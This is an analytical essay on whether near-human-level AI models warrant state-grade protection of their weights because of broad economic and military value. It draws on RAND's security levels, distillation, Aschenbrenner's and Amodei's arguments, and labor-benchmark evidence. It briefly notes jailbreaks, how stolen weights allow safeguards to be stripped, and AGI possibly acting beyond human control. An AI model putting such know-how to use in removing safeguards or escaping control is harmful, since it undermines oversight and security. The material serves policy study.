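# Broad economic and military advantage from near-human-level AI models as a national security threshold

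## What the threshold is for, and the terms needed to judge it

A national security threshold for AI models marks the point at which the theft of a model would harm the country as well as the company that trained it. Many of the thresholds that AI companies have published are based on a single dangerous skill, such as helping to make a biological weapon. In 2024 several writers on strategy argued for a different kind of threshold. They held that a model approaching general human ability becomes a national asset because of its overall economic and military value, even if it isn't especially good at anything lethal. Critics reply that "overall value" is too vague a standard for deciding how well a company should guard a model or when a government may step in.

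AI that matches skilled humans across most cognitive work is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). Definitions differ, and the choice of definition changes where the threshold falls. The models closest to AGI are frontier models, which are general-purpose models that perform near the best of their time. *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the British defense institute RUSI, gives GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as examples, though such lists go out of date within months.

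### Model weights and the service built on them

Training an AI model adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts its data well. The weights hold what the model has learned, and the company stores them in a file. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-lead of a task force on protecting AI, described weights as massive matrices that mostly sit in data centers, and said some researchers still kept copies on their own laptops. Anyone who can read the file can copy it. Copying leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice, and nobody can recall the copy. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a report from an American research organization that supplies much of this field's vocabulary, cites one leading model that had already leaked irretrievably and a second that arguably had.

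Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training it and pays only to run it. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, which are words or parts of words. At that price, the money that trained GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, but might be able to infer it from the weights. These cost figures are for models that newer ones have long since overtaken, and they don't account for scale. A few chips can run a few copies of a stolen model, but running enough copies to matter to an economy takes data centers.

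Weights are also easier to protect than a company's other secrets. An engineer can memorize an architecture, and many colleagues need to know it to do their jobs. Training data often comes from public sources. The weights of a frontier model, by contrast, run to terabytes, and few of the people who use the model need to read the whole file, so a company can keep it behind an interface that resists copying. A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), covers training techniques, which leak more easily. It points out that a stolen weight file provides a working model at once, while a stolen technique helps only someone with the chips, data and engineers to train with it. The technique may still be more valuable in the long run, since it improves every later model.

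Customers of a closed model don't have access to its weights. They send requests to the company's servers, where the company can monitor use and intervene. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the protections around its Claude models: classifiers that screen for dangerous use, exemptions for trusted users, and an ongoing search for jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its restrictions. These protections all depend on the company running the model. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) explains that the weights also need guarding because someone who obtains them may be able to remove any safeguard trained into the model or deployed with it. NTIA, the American government's telecommunications agency, made a related point that developers of openly released models are less able to monitor misuse when users run the models on their own machines than when they access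 them over the internet.

Protecting a model's weights does not prevent distillation, in which a rival sends the model large numbers of requests and trains a second model on the answers. This transfers part of the ability without the weights. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, reported a warning from the NSA, CISA and the FBI that AI companies based in China do this to American frontier models. RAND includes distillation among its 38 ways of attacking a model, but locks on a data center do little to stop it. Weight security also serves no purpose once a developer has published the weights.

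### What follows when a model crosses the line

A threshold is a rule that specifies something to measure, a value, and what someone must or may do once a model passes that value. Such rules are already common in the industry. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve companies and lists capability thresholds and security for model weights among the elements they share.

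In company policies, the consequence of crossing the threshold is usually a duty to protect the model better. A government could also offer help, such as the national program Nevo proposes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* to secure American AI systems against the most capable attackers. It could restrict transfer, for instance by requiring a license to send the weights abroad. Or it could take control of the company's AI work. The 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* leans toward government control, citing a security expert's estimate that only something close to a government project could bring China's chance of stealing AGI weights below 10%. These consequences need different amounts of evidence, so a rough measure may be good enough to justify stronger security but far too rough to justify taking over a company.

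If the threshold is too high, a company may leave a valuable model poorly protected, and if it is too low, researchers work under restrictions to protect models that foreign states would have little interest in. Google explicitly weighs these risks in its threshold for cyberattacks. It accepts that well-resourced states might want a model that greatly assists attackers, but recommends fairly modest security because automated defenses could reduce the harm and stricter measures would slow innovation.

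A voluntary threshold also binds only the company that adopts it, and that company can later revise it. Anthropic once committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI, reports that the policy's third version dropped that commitment and turned some of the company's stricter security goals into recommendations for the whole industry, though it did not lower any existing protection. Anthropic argues that a developer who stops alone may fall behind less careful ones. Google similarly expects its recommended security levels to work only if all frontier developers apply them.

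### One dangerous skill, or broad ability

Testers applying a hazard threshold look for a single dangerous skill. A model crosses Google's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. Applying that definition requires judgment, but it is specific enough that testers can write a scenario, have the model work on it and ask experts to assess the result.

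Under a general-capability threshold, testers look at the model's overall ability or value. Anthropic has a threshold close to this, for AI that could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams. It is concerned with fields where fast progress could cause "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power", including energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. The company doesn't tie the threshold to a particular weapon or attack, and is worried about the combined effect of everything that much skilled labor could achieve.

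Although the concern is broad economic and military advantage, Anthropic currently evaluates only AI research, partly because it finds that field easier to assess than the others. It will treat the threshold as crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it takes to mean within a factor of five, or if AI progress doubles in pace and automation plausibly accounts for much of the change. Doubling means two years of progress in one. If more computing and better algorithms normally multiply a developer's effective resources by nine in a year, the doubled pace would multiply them by 81. A model's results on either test may not reflect its usefulness elsewhere, such as in a shipyard or a finance ministry. A general-capability threshold would have to cover those uses too, which makes it more open to the charge of vagueness.

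The likely thief of the model's weights also differs. Small groups that could not otherwise make a crude biological weapon benefit most from help with one, but Google reasons that they are unlikely to be skilled enough hackers to steal the weights. Broad ability is most useful to large states, which already have the chips, engineers and industries to use it and also have the best spies.

### RAND's five security levels

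Companies and officials mostly use the scale RAND published in 2024 to match protections against theft to the type of attacker. Its five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each correspond to a class of attacker. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the definitions, including the staff, time and money each class can spend on one operation.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of one operation |
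|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy opportunities | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with far fewer resources but real access |
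| SL4 | Leading state hacking institutions in their standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with infrastructure built over decades |

The same country can appear in both of the last two rows, SL4 and SL5, depending on how badly it wants the file. RAND estimates that a leading cyber power can mount more than a hundred SL4-sized operations a year, but only a handful of SL5-sized ones. Whether a near-AGI model needs SL5, which amounts to state-grade security, therefore depends on whether some government would choose it as one of those few targets. The choice would depend on how much economic and military advantage the model would bring.

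RAND says that a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" the attackers in its row, but that one at SL5 only "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of them. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and expected that companies would need help from the national security community to reach it. The 32 experts it interviewed largely agreed about the measures for the two lowest levels but disagreed about the highest. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

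A level is thus a goal, and its list of measures is an estimate of what the goal requires. RAND's lists include two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, but RAND offers them as benchmarks, not as a compliance standard. Google adopts the goals without the lists, so two companies can both claim SL4 and have quite different controls.

The two sorts of threshold call for different levels of security on this scale. For its weapons threshold, Google recommends what it calls level 2+, which is SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals. It recommends level 4 for a model that could do the work of any of its own AI research teams at comparable cost. Anthropic also arrives at roughly SL4 for its automated-research threshold. Neither company asks for SL5, though Anthropic plans ambitious research into defenses against the best-resourced attackers.

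Actual security is lower. In May 2025 Thiergart guessed that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. In December 2026 *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report in which two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3. Both are outsiders' accounts of confidential matters, and assigning a level is partly a matter of opinion, but under either account the leading developers could probably keep out a criminal gang but not reliably a capable state.

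### The order of the work

Anyone setting or judging a general-capability threshold should first break the claim behind it into premises that evidence could contradict. They should then test the economic half of the claim, because an economy gains from a technology through diffusion, its spread into productive use, which can lag far behind invention. The military half needs a separate test, because a lead of some months in models may not give armed forces an advantage they can use. Next, they should estimate how much a thief would gain from stealing a model. That gain could be much smaller than the owner's, particularly if the thief is short of chips or the stolen model soon goes out of date.

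If the loss still looks large, the next step is to choose a proxy for national advantage, which cannot be measured directly from a model. The proxy might be a test score, training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model), or the model's time horizon (the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled human would take). The proxy then needs a threshold value, and a rule for revising that value as models improve and the same ability becomes cheaper. After that, one can attach a security level to the threshold, given some idea of which attackers the model will attract. The final decision is what the state may do about a model that crosses the threshold.

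## Stating the 2024 argument as premises that can be tested

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the argument its best-known form in Situational Awareness, a 165-page series of essays published in June 2024. In the chapter on security, "Lock Down the Labs", he warned that a rival who stole the weights of a finished model would match trillions of dollars of investment in one step. He predicted that within a few years AGI secrets would be the United States' most important defense secrets, deserving the same protection as the B-21 bomber's blueprints. He thought AI companies were guarding them about as carefully as ordinary business software.

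In a later chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he explains why the file would be so valuable. He expects AGI to take over AI research and quickly produce superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human expert. This process is often called an intelligence explosion. A country with superintelligence would have the equivalent of billions of scientists and engineers working day and night, who might make a century of military progress in less than ten years. Aschenbrenner also thinks that once robots can do physical work, economic growth could reach tens of percent a year. An economy growing at 30% a year becomes almost 14 times larger in a decade, compared with about a fifth larger at 2%.

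Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how much a technological lead matters in war. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. The coalition nevertheless won the ground war in 100 hours. By his figures, it lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He credits a lead of 20 to 30 years in equipment such as guided munitions, early stealth aircraft, and tank sights with longer range at night and through dust.

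Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the US-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq in the Gulf War. The comparison works only if AI speeds up military research about tenfold, fitting a century of progress into a decade. A lead of two or three years would then equal the 20 to 30 years that separated the two armies. If AI only doubled the pace, the same lead would equal four to six years. The coalition had also already built its equipment and trained soldiers to use it, while a superintelligence would at first have only designs. Aschenbrenner suggests ways around that delay, such as hacking good enough to shut down an enemy's forces, but he admits that unknown frictions could slow things down.

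All of these claims are about superintelligence. Aschenbrenner says much less about a model that only matches skilled people, and fears it mainly because of what it could build next.

### The commission's recommendation and Amodei's essay

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended to Congress a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for and acquire AGI (*U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, 2024). Congress had set up the commission to monitor the security effects of trade with China. The commission's *2024 Report to Congress* lists the program first among its ten key recommendations, and all 12 commissioners voted to approve the report.

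The commissioners reasoned that whichever country leads in technologies with first-mover advantages will tip the balance of power. For the economic gain, they cited a McKinsey estimate that AI in general could add up to $4.4 trillion a year to the world economy. For the military gain, they listed uses such as unmanned vehicles, data processing and decision-making, none of which requires AGI. They asked for two specific steps, neither of which concerns the theft of model weights: multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data center companies, and a defense priority rating for the things those companies need.

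The 2024 argument's definition of AGI is hard to apply because it combines two thresholds. It describes systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A model that equaled a competent accountant, chemist and programmer would arguably meet the first threshold but not the second. Models might reach the first years before the second, and anyone who adopts this definition has to choose between them.

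Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, reached a similar view of national power from a more hopeful starting point. *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024) is mainly about what could go well, and suggests that AI might compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into a decade. According to Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence*, he also envisioned that AI might secure the long-term dominance of Western democracies. In an early 2025 interview with Schneider, host of the ChinaTalk podcast, he explained what his phrase for such AI, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", implies for security. He asked listeners to picture a new country of 10 million people, each a Nobel-level expert in every field. He said it would speed up the economy and science, and probably also help analyze intelligence and control swarms of drones.

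### Five premises and a conclusion

None of these writers set out the argument step by step. Put together, their claims amount to this:

1. A near-AGI model, on a definition close to Aschenbrenner's, can do most skilled cognitive work.
2. A country that has such a model gains a broad economic advantage.
3. It also gains a broad military advantage.
4. The advantage depends on staying ahead of rivals.
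5. A rival who steals the weights acquires much of the advantage.

Therefore, the weights need state-grade security before a model reaches that level.

Premise 1 depends heavily on which definition is used. Amodei's geniuses are far above the level of most skilled workers, and the commission's closing words describe an even higher level. On any of these definitions, the premise would be in doubt if models kept earning expert scores on tests but employers still needed experts to do the work.

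Premises 2 and 3 are claims about countries. Premise 2 would look weak if economies with access to the best models grew no faster than those using models a year or two older. Premise 3 would look weak if armed forces with better models could not plan, build or fight any better than forces without them. Both premises could be false even if many people found a model useful.

Premise 4 limits how much security can achieve. If China's best developer is six months behind, stealing an American model on the day it is finished gains China about six months. Preventing the theft preserves that lead until China has an equally good model of its own. The benefit is larger if six months is enough time to build something decisive, and smaller if China can also copy the model by distillation or hire away the engineers who know the methods.

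Aschenbrenner rejects the argument that the United States could stay ahead after a leak by moving faster in other ways, because he thinks China could build more. He notes that China added roughly as much electricity capacity in the previous decade as the United States has in total. If stolen weights gave China an equal model, its advantage in electricity and construction might put it ahead. But by the same reasoning, premise 5 depends on the thief's own resources, above all its chips.

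Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow without two further assumptions. One is that state-grade security takes a long time to build, since otherwise a company could wait to start building it until its model was nearly finished. Aschenbrenner says it probably takes many years. The other is that the security does less harm than the theft it prevents. He argues that a 10% slowdown would clearly be better than losing the country's whole advantage.

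That comparison is too favorable to security. It treats theft as certain without the new measures, and it measures speed, when the premise is about lead. Working 10% slower for three years sets a country back about 3.6 months, which is a modest part of a two-year lead but more than half of a six-month lead. Strict security could still be worth having with the shorter lead, depending on how likely a theft was and how soon the rival would catch up anyway.

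### Three reasons a model might be valuable

The 2024 argument runs together three reasons why a model would matter to a country. They lead to different thresholds.

A model may be valuable for the work it can do at its current level. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, gave the Senate the example of a company announcing a model that can produce the equivalent of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of human programmers. Those programmers would be useful to any country, whether or not its rivals had them. A threshold based on this value would measure performance across many kinds of work.

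A model may also be valuable because it speeds up AI research. Its main use would then be helping to build the next model, and it could matter enormously even if it were useless in a factory or a ministry. The right test would be how much of a research team's work it can do, which is roughly how Anthropic's threshold for automated research already works.

Finally, a model may be valuable because nobody else has one as good. Amodei had this in mind when he told Schneider that a two-year lead over China might let American developers spend six months making their own models safe. Anthropic also had it in mind when it set out two scenarios for 2028. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*, America leads by 12 to 24 months in one scenario, and Chinese developers have nearly caught up in the other. A threshold based on this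 value would have to measure how far a model is ahead of its nearest rival.

The differences appear once rivals catch up. Suppose an American model crosses a threshold in January, and a Chinese company publishes the weights of an equally good one in September. The American model can still do the same work, but guarding it from China no longer achieves anything. A threshold set as a fixed test score would still require guarding the model unless it came with a rule for releasing old models from that requirement. If the model's value lay in research, the American company might already have used it to build a successor, and its security effort should move to the successor and the methods behind it.

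Amodei mixed these reasons in a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He said that a country with powerful AI facing one without it could be like World War II Marines facing medieval swordsmen, and that the same might be true against a country three years behind. A country without powerful AI lacks a whole kind of labor, while a country three years behind may have plenty of that labor, only of lower quality. For the second country, the comparison holds only if three years of AI progress makes an enormous difference in war.

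Being ahead is also the most contested of the three reasons. The physicist Max Tegmark associates Amodei and RAND with an "entente" strategy for AGI. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, he argues that this strategy is against America's own security interests, whatever one's geopolitical preferences. Someone who agrees with him might still want to guard the weights, if only to keep dangerous models from spreading.

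### The threshold implicit in *Situational Awareness*

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner indicated only roughly when model weights would need state-grade protection, without giving a test score or an amount of computing power. He wrote that protecting weights was not yet very important in 2024, because stealing GPT-4 without the recipe behind it would not do much for China. He most feared the theft of an automated AI researcher just before an intelligence explosion. China could use the stolen model to automate its own AI research, even if it had previously been far behind, and the American lead would disappear.

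His threshold therefore lies above GPT-4 and no higher than a model that can do AI research by itself. It is based on the value of faster AI research, even though his rhetoric about economic and military power suggests something broader. A model that could do the work of most lawyers and accountants but was poor at AI research would be a great economic asset, yet his worst case gives no reason to think that losing it would be a disaster. By his argument, a narrow system that was brilliant at AI research and mediocre at everything else would need the strongest protection.

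Aschenbrenner also needs a second, earlier trigger, because defenses take time to build. He thought AGI might be three or four years away, and concluded that a crash effort on security had to begin at once. A company following his advice would start building state-grade security once AGI was forecast to be close enough, and would need to finish before a test showed that it had arrived. He warned that a company that waits for the test must choose between continuing with inadequate security and pausing for years while it builds defenses. Amodei has also described a threshold, but without any such timing. He told Schneider that he didn't want China to get a very powerful model, whether by theft or by open release, and that a model that isn't very powerful is "not concerning either way".

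Aschenbrenner wanted the methods for building AGI protected sooner than the weights because he believed companies were already developing those methods in 2024. He expected these secrets to become as valuable as having a computing cluster 10 to 100 times larger. He cites the physicist Enrico Fermi, who in 1940 reluctantly agreed not to publish his measurements of graphite. German scientists then measured graphite incorrectly and turned to heavy water, and their project never recovered. Fermi kept a research finding secret, so the example supports guarding methods more than guarding a finished model.

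### Later versions of the argument

In March 2025, Jim Mitre of RAND told a Senate subcommittee that AGI presents five problems for national security. His testimony drew on a paper he had written the month before with his colleague Joel Predd. AGI might suddenly produce a decisive "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack that leaves an enemy unable to retaliate. It might shift the balance of power more gradually, help nonexperts make dangerous weapons, or act on its own beyond human control. The race to build it might also cause a conflict before anyone succeeds.

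The second item, on gradual shifts in power, is closest to the argument for a general-capability threshold, while the help for nonexperts calls for an ordinary hazard threshold. Mitre qualified the second item, citing the political scientist Michael Horowitz, by saying that adopting a military technology has historically mattered more than inventing it first. If that is true of AGI, a country could have the best model and still lose its advantage to one that reorganizes its armed forces faster. Premise 4 would then be about a lead in adoption, and a thief's ability to use a stolen model would matter as much as the theft.

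Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), agreed that superintelligence could be decisive but doubted that rivals would let one country reach it unopposed. They expected a threatened state to sabotage the leading project by hacking it or, in the extreme, attacking its data centers. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They also wanted developers to secure their model weights, especially against terrorists and other rogue actors. On their account, a country can lose its lead to sabotage even if its weights are never stolen, and security measures that prevent theft may not prevent sabotage.

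In a paper on international security, OpenAI gave a historical reason to look at general ability, writing that general-purpose technologies and long-run changes in economic strength have often affected the balance of power more than particular weapons have. Those changes usually took a long time, so the history is weaker support for a threshold that a model crosses on a particular day. Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, call the threshold to AGI "unknown, potentially unknowable". If they are right, a security rule can't use AGI itself as the threshold and will need a proxy.

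Amodei's claims have grown since 2024. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported his warning that powerful AI may be the most serious national security threat in a century. *Policy on the AI Exponential* later expanded his imaginary country to 100 million geniuses, with 10 million each working on military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research, intelligence and general science. A thief who stole the model weights could run only as many of these geniuses as its own chips allowed.

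His policy proposals are narrower than his argument. He wants the government to be able to block a model only if it presents unacceptable risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that could accelerate the other three. Broad economic or military value would not be grounds for blocking a model. He does ask for strong protection of weights at companies developing advanced AI. But his main evidence that models already matter strategically is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking ability, which a hazard threshold for cyberattacks would already cover.

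### The forecast of AGI by 2027

The urgency of the argument depends on when near-AGI models arrive. Aschenbrenner called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" (quoted in The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*). *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) explains that he counted tenfold increases in effective compute by multiplying several sources of growth. These included more training compute and better algorithms, which added about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly a threefold gain. He estimated that models had gone from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high school student in the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and argued that another jump of the same size could take them to expert level.

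The most detailed early objection, *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024), appeared two months later in the legal and security publication *Lawfare*. Kannegieter argued that comparing models with schoolchildren hides how different their strengths are. GPT-4 could write in iambic pentameter, but it could not reliably multiply long numbers, and lawyers had filed briefs citing cases that a model had invented. He also argued that language models cannot reason, citing ARC, a set of abstract puzzles on which the best model scored 43% and people averaged 84%. He expected developers to run short of good training data, and thought fabricated answers would ruin research in which each result builds on the last. In a survey he cited, AI researchers gave even odds of automating work like their own by 2060.

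The claim about reasoning no longer holds. By December 2026, AI had proved mathematical theorems that had been open for decades, and models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Amodei says that models now write most of the code at the major AI companies, four years after they could barely write a coherent line. Some of Kannegieter's other points are still reasonable. Much expertise has never been written down, and deciding which experiments are worth running is a different skill from writing code, even if models write most of a company's code.

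Aschenbrenner's date could therefore still prove right or wrong, but it looks far more reasonable than it did to his critics in 2024. In January 2026, Amodei thought powerful AI could arrive within one to two years, in 2027 or early 2028. Both men have a financial interest in being believed, since Amodei sells AI models and Aschenbrenner started an investment fund based on his forecast.

Kannegieter also worried that a false deadline would lead to bad policy. Leaders who think they have three years to win an existential race may nationalize companies or shut out foreign researchers, whereas with another ten years they could work on safety and build trust with rivals. This is a good reason to demand strong evidence before taking steps that are hard to undo, but a weaker reason to delay work on security. A company that builds its defenses too early loses some speed and money, while one that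 builds them too late may have its model weights stolen, which can't be undone. If state-grade security takes three years to build, a developer expecting AGI in 2027 should have started in 2024, and one expecting it in 2030 would have to start in 2027.

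## Testing the claim of broad economic advantage

A model can make its developer rich and save its customers a great deal of money without giving its home country an edge over a rival. A London law firm that pays for an American model gets the same help as a Boston firm, even though Britain doesn't hold the weights. For general ability to become a national advantage, the model has to do work that people would otherwise pay for, at acceptable quality and lower cost. The savings have to raise output in enough of the economy to show up in national figures. The rival must also lack access to the model and have nothing nearly as good of its own.

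Price also affects how the gains are split between countries. OpenAI charges 2.5 times as much per token for GPT-6 Astra as for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026). What foreign customers pay is income for the United States, but any savings beyond that stay abroad.

### How well models do paid work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is OpenAI's broad test of office work, covering 44 mostly digital occupations from the nine largest sectors of the American economy. People in those occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, each of which takes an expert about seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals compared a model's work with a human expert's without being told which was which.

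When GDPval launched, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human expert in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* later reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI published no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, as EconoTimes noted in October 2026. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* puts Claude Opus 5.5 first among newer models, but it ranks models against each other, so it doesn't show how far they are from a professional.

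A score of 84.9% on GDPval doesn't mean a model can do 84.9% of a job. The prompt contains everything the model needs to know, whereas an employee often spends much of the day finding out what the boss or client wants. The test also leaves out physical work, conversations with other people, and work that depends on proprietary software or unwritten knowledge. When Patwardhan and colleagues gave models less context, they performed worse.

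Models do much worse on the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built from real freelance projects. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes 240 projects from freelancers on the website Upwork, in fields including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The average project took a person 28.9 hours and cost $632.60, though half cost $200 or less. Human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the professional's.

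When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Scale Labs' current leaderboard lists Opus 5.5 at 21.25% and GPT-6 Astra at 20.83%, equivalent to 51 and 50 of 240 projects. The top score has risen more than eightfold in about a year, but the best agents still fail on nearly four in five projects.

The kind of work seems to explain the large gap between the two tests' scores better than its length does. Many of the freelance projects require an agent to operate specialist design or video software and notice when the result looks wrong. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* found that success on the freelance projects didn't fall as the human completion time rose. Models finished some digital art and coding in minutes that would take a person hours, but couldn't reliably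 transcribe music or playtest a real-time game.

Economic advantage also depends on what a model costs to run. The testers let an earlier model, Fable 5, spend up to $150 on each project, and it succeeded on 15.8% of them. If a client tried it first on every project and it used the full budget each time, the client would spend $150 per project to save an average of about $100, which is 15.8% of the average project price. Clients would do better by giving it only the kinds of project it is good at, so a model with a low average score can still have many profitable uses.

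Even a very high score on either test would not show that a model can do a whole job from start to finish. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on these tests to track real usefulness, but argue that the tasks are too self-contained to show this. Their employer, the research group Epoch AI, later tried six models on its own work. Hong (2026) reported that none of them met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its index of general capability. Epoch is a single small employer in an unusual business, but its trial tests whether a model can replace a worker more directly than a set of separate tasks does.

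The gains also may not be broad. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) predict in *GDPx* that the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come from a few fields that can make good use of frontier models, such as chip design, finance and software. The best model scored only 12% on their test of those fields, which leaves out government, real estate and insurance. If they are right, a country's early gains would depend on how many of those industries it has.

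### From faster work to more output

Software is the best place to look for AI's effect on output, because programmers adopted AI early and their work leaves public records. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier and compared what each did next.

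The effect of AI coding tools shrank at every step toward a finished product. Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised, produced about 17 times as many lines of code. Their commits (saved sets of changes) rose by 180%, the number of projects they worked on by 50%, and releases (packaged versions for users) by only 30%.

Demirer and colleagues explain this with the idea of weak links. People still have to review the code and decide what to release, so a large amount of new code ends up waiting for them. The researchers estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and the human work that follows it. This measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero, the two are needed in fixed proportions, and at any value below one, even unlimited code would raise final output by only a limited amount.

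Customers may be another bottleneck. In four large app stores, the number of new apps generally grew, but total use of new apps did not. The extra apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet. The data also exclude software that companies write for themselves, where faster programmers might help more.

To gain a national advantage from AI, a country also has to use it more, or better, than its rival does. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) used a trained classifier to spot AI-written code in 30 million commits. It estimates that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the United States, but that the American lead over other countries is shrinking. The productivity gain was 3.6% by the end of 2024, according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*, and all of it went to experienced programmers, who used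 AI less than beginners did. These figures are for older tools, but they show that heavy use can bring only a small gain in output.

Measures of output miss some of the value that goes to consumers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that American consumers get $172 billion a year more in value from generative AI than they pay for it, or about 0.6% of a $30 trillion economy. But much of this value comes from free or cheap services, and a government can't easily tax it or spend it on the military.

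### A growth calculation

Economists have a simple rule for turning savings on tasks into national productivity:

productivity gain ≈ share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

If AI cuts the cost of a tenth of the economy's work by a fifth, the economy can produce about 2% more with the same resources. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu likewise multiplied the share of work affected by the average cost saving. For the share, he took earlier estimates that AI could affect about 20% of tasks and that automating about 23% of those would be profitable within ten years, which gives 4.6% of all tasks. For the saving, experiments suggested that AI cut labor costs by about 27%. Since labor is a little over half of all costs, he put the average cost saving on the affected tasks at 14.4%.

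Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives 0.66% over ten years. An earlier version of Acemoglu's paper gave 0.71%. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) notes that this is only about 0.07% a year and suggests that 0.71 percentage points would be more plausible. Acemoglu thought even his figure might be too high, because the early experiments used tasks that were easy for AI to learn.

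Acemoglu's estimate is now mainly of historical interest, because the models he had evidence on were much weaker than today's. A near-AGI model in Aschenbrenner's sense, one that can do most skilled cognitive work, would be stronger still. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) kept Acemoglu's framework but allowed AI to affect more occupations, and more strongly. The same adjustments can be made for a near-AGI model.

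Suppose such a model can do half of the economy's tasks, measured by value, and within ten years businesses find it worth using for half of those, or 25% of the total. Suppose also that it cuts labor costs on the tasks it is used for by 60%, which cuts their total costs by about 32%. The gain over ten years is then 25% times 32%, or 8%. If businesses used the model for everything it could do, the gain would double to 16%.

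| Case | Share of tasks affected | Average cost saving | Gain over ten years | Extra growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's 2024 estimate | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% | 0.07 points |
| Near-AGI model, half adopted | 25% | 32% | 8% | 0.8 points |
| Near-AGI model, fully adopted | 50% | 32% | 16% | 1.5 points |

The assumptions in the last two rows are guesses, and the rule is only rough for changes this large. The tasks AI doesn't do also limit the gains. If AI did half of the economy's tasks at no cost, but every product still needed the other half in the same proportion, output could at most double.

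An extra 0.8 points of growth a year would be a great success for any rich country, but the advantage over a rival that follows the same path one year later is much smaller. The rival's economy would be only about 0.8% smaller than it would have been without the delay. For a $30 trillion economy, this is $240 billion a year, a large sum but less than a typical recession costs. The gap doesn't widen as long as the lag stays at one year, and it would be half as large with a lag of six months.

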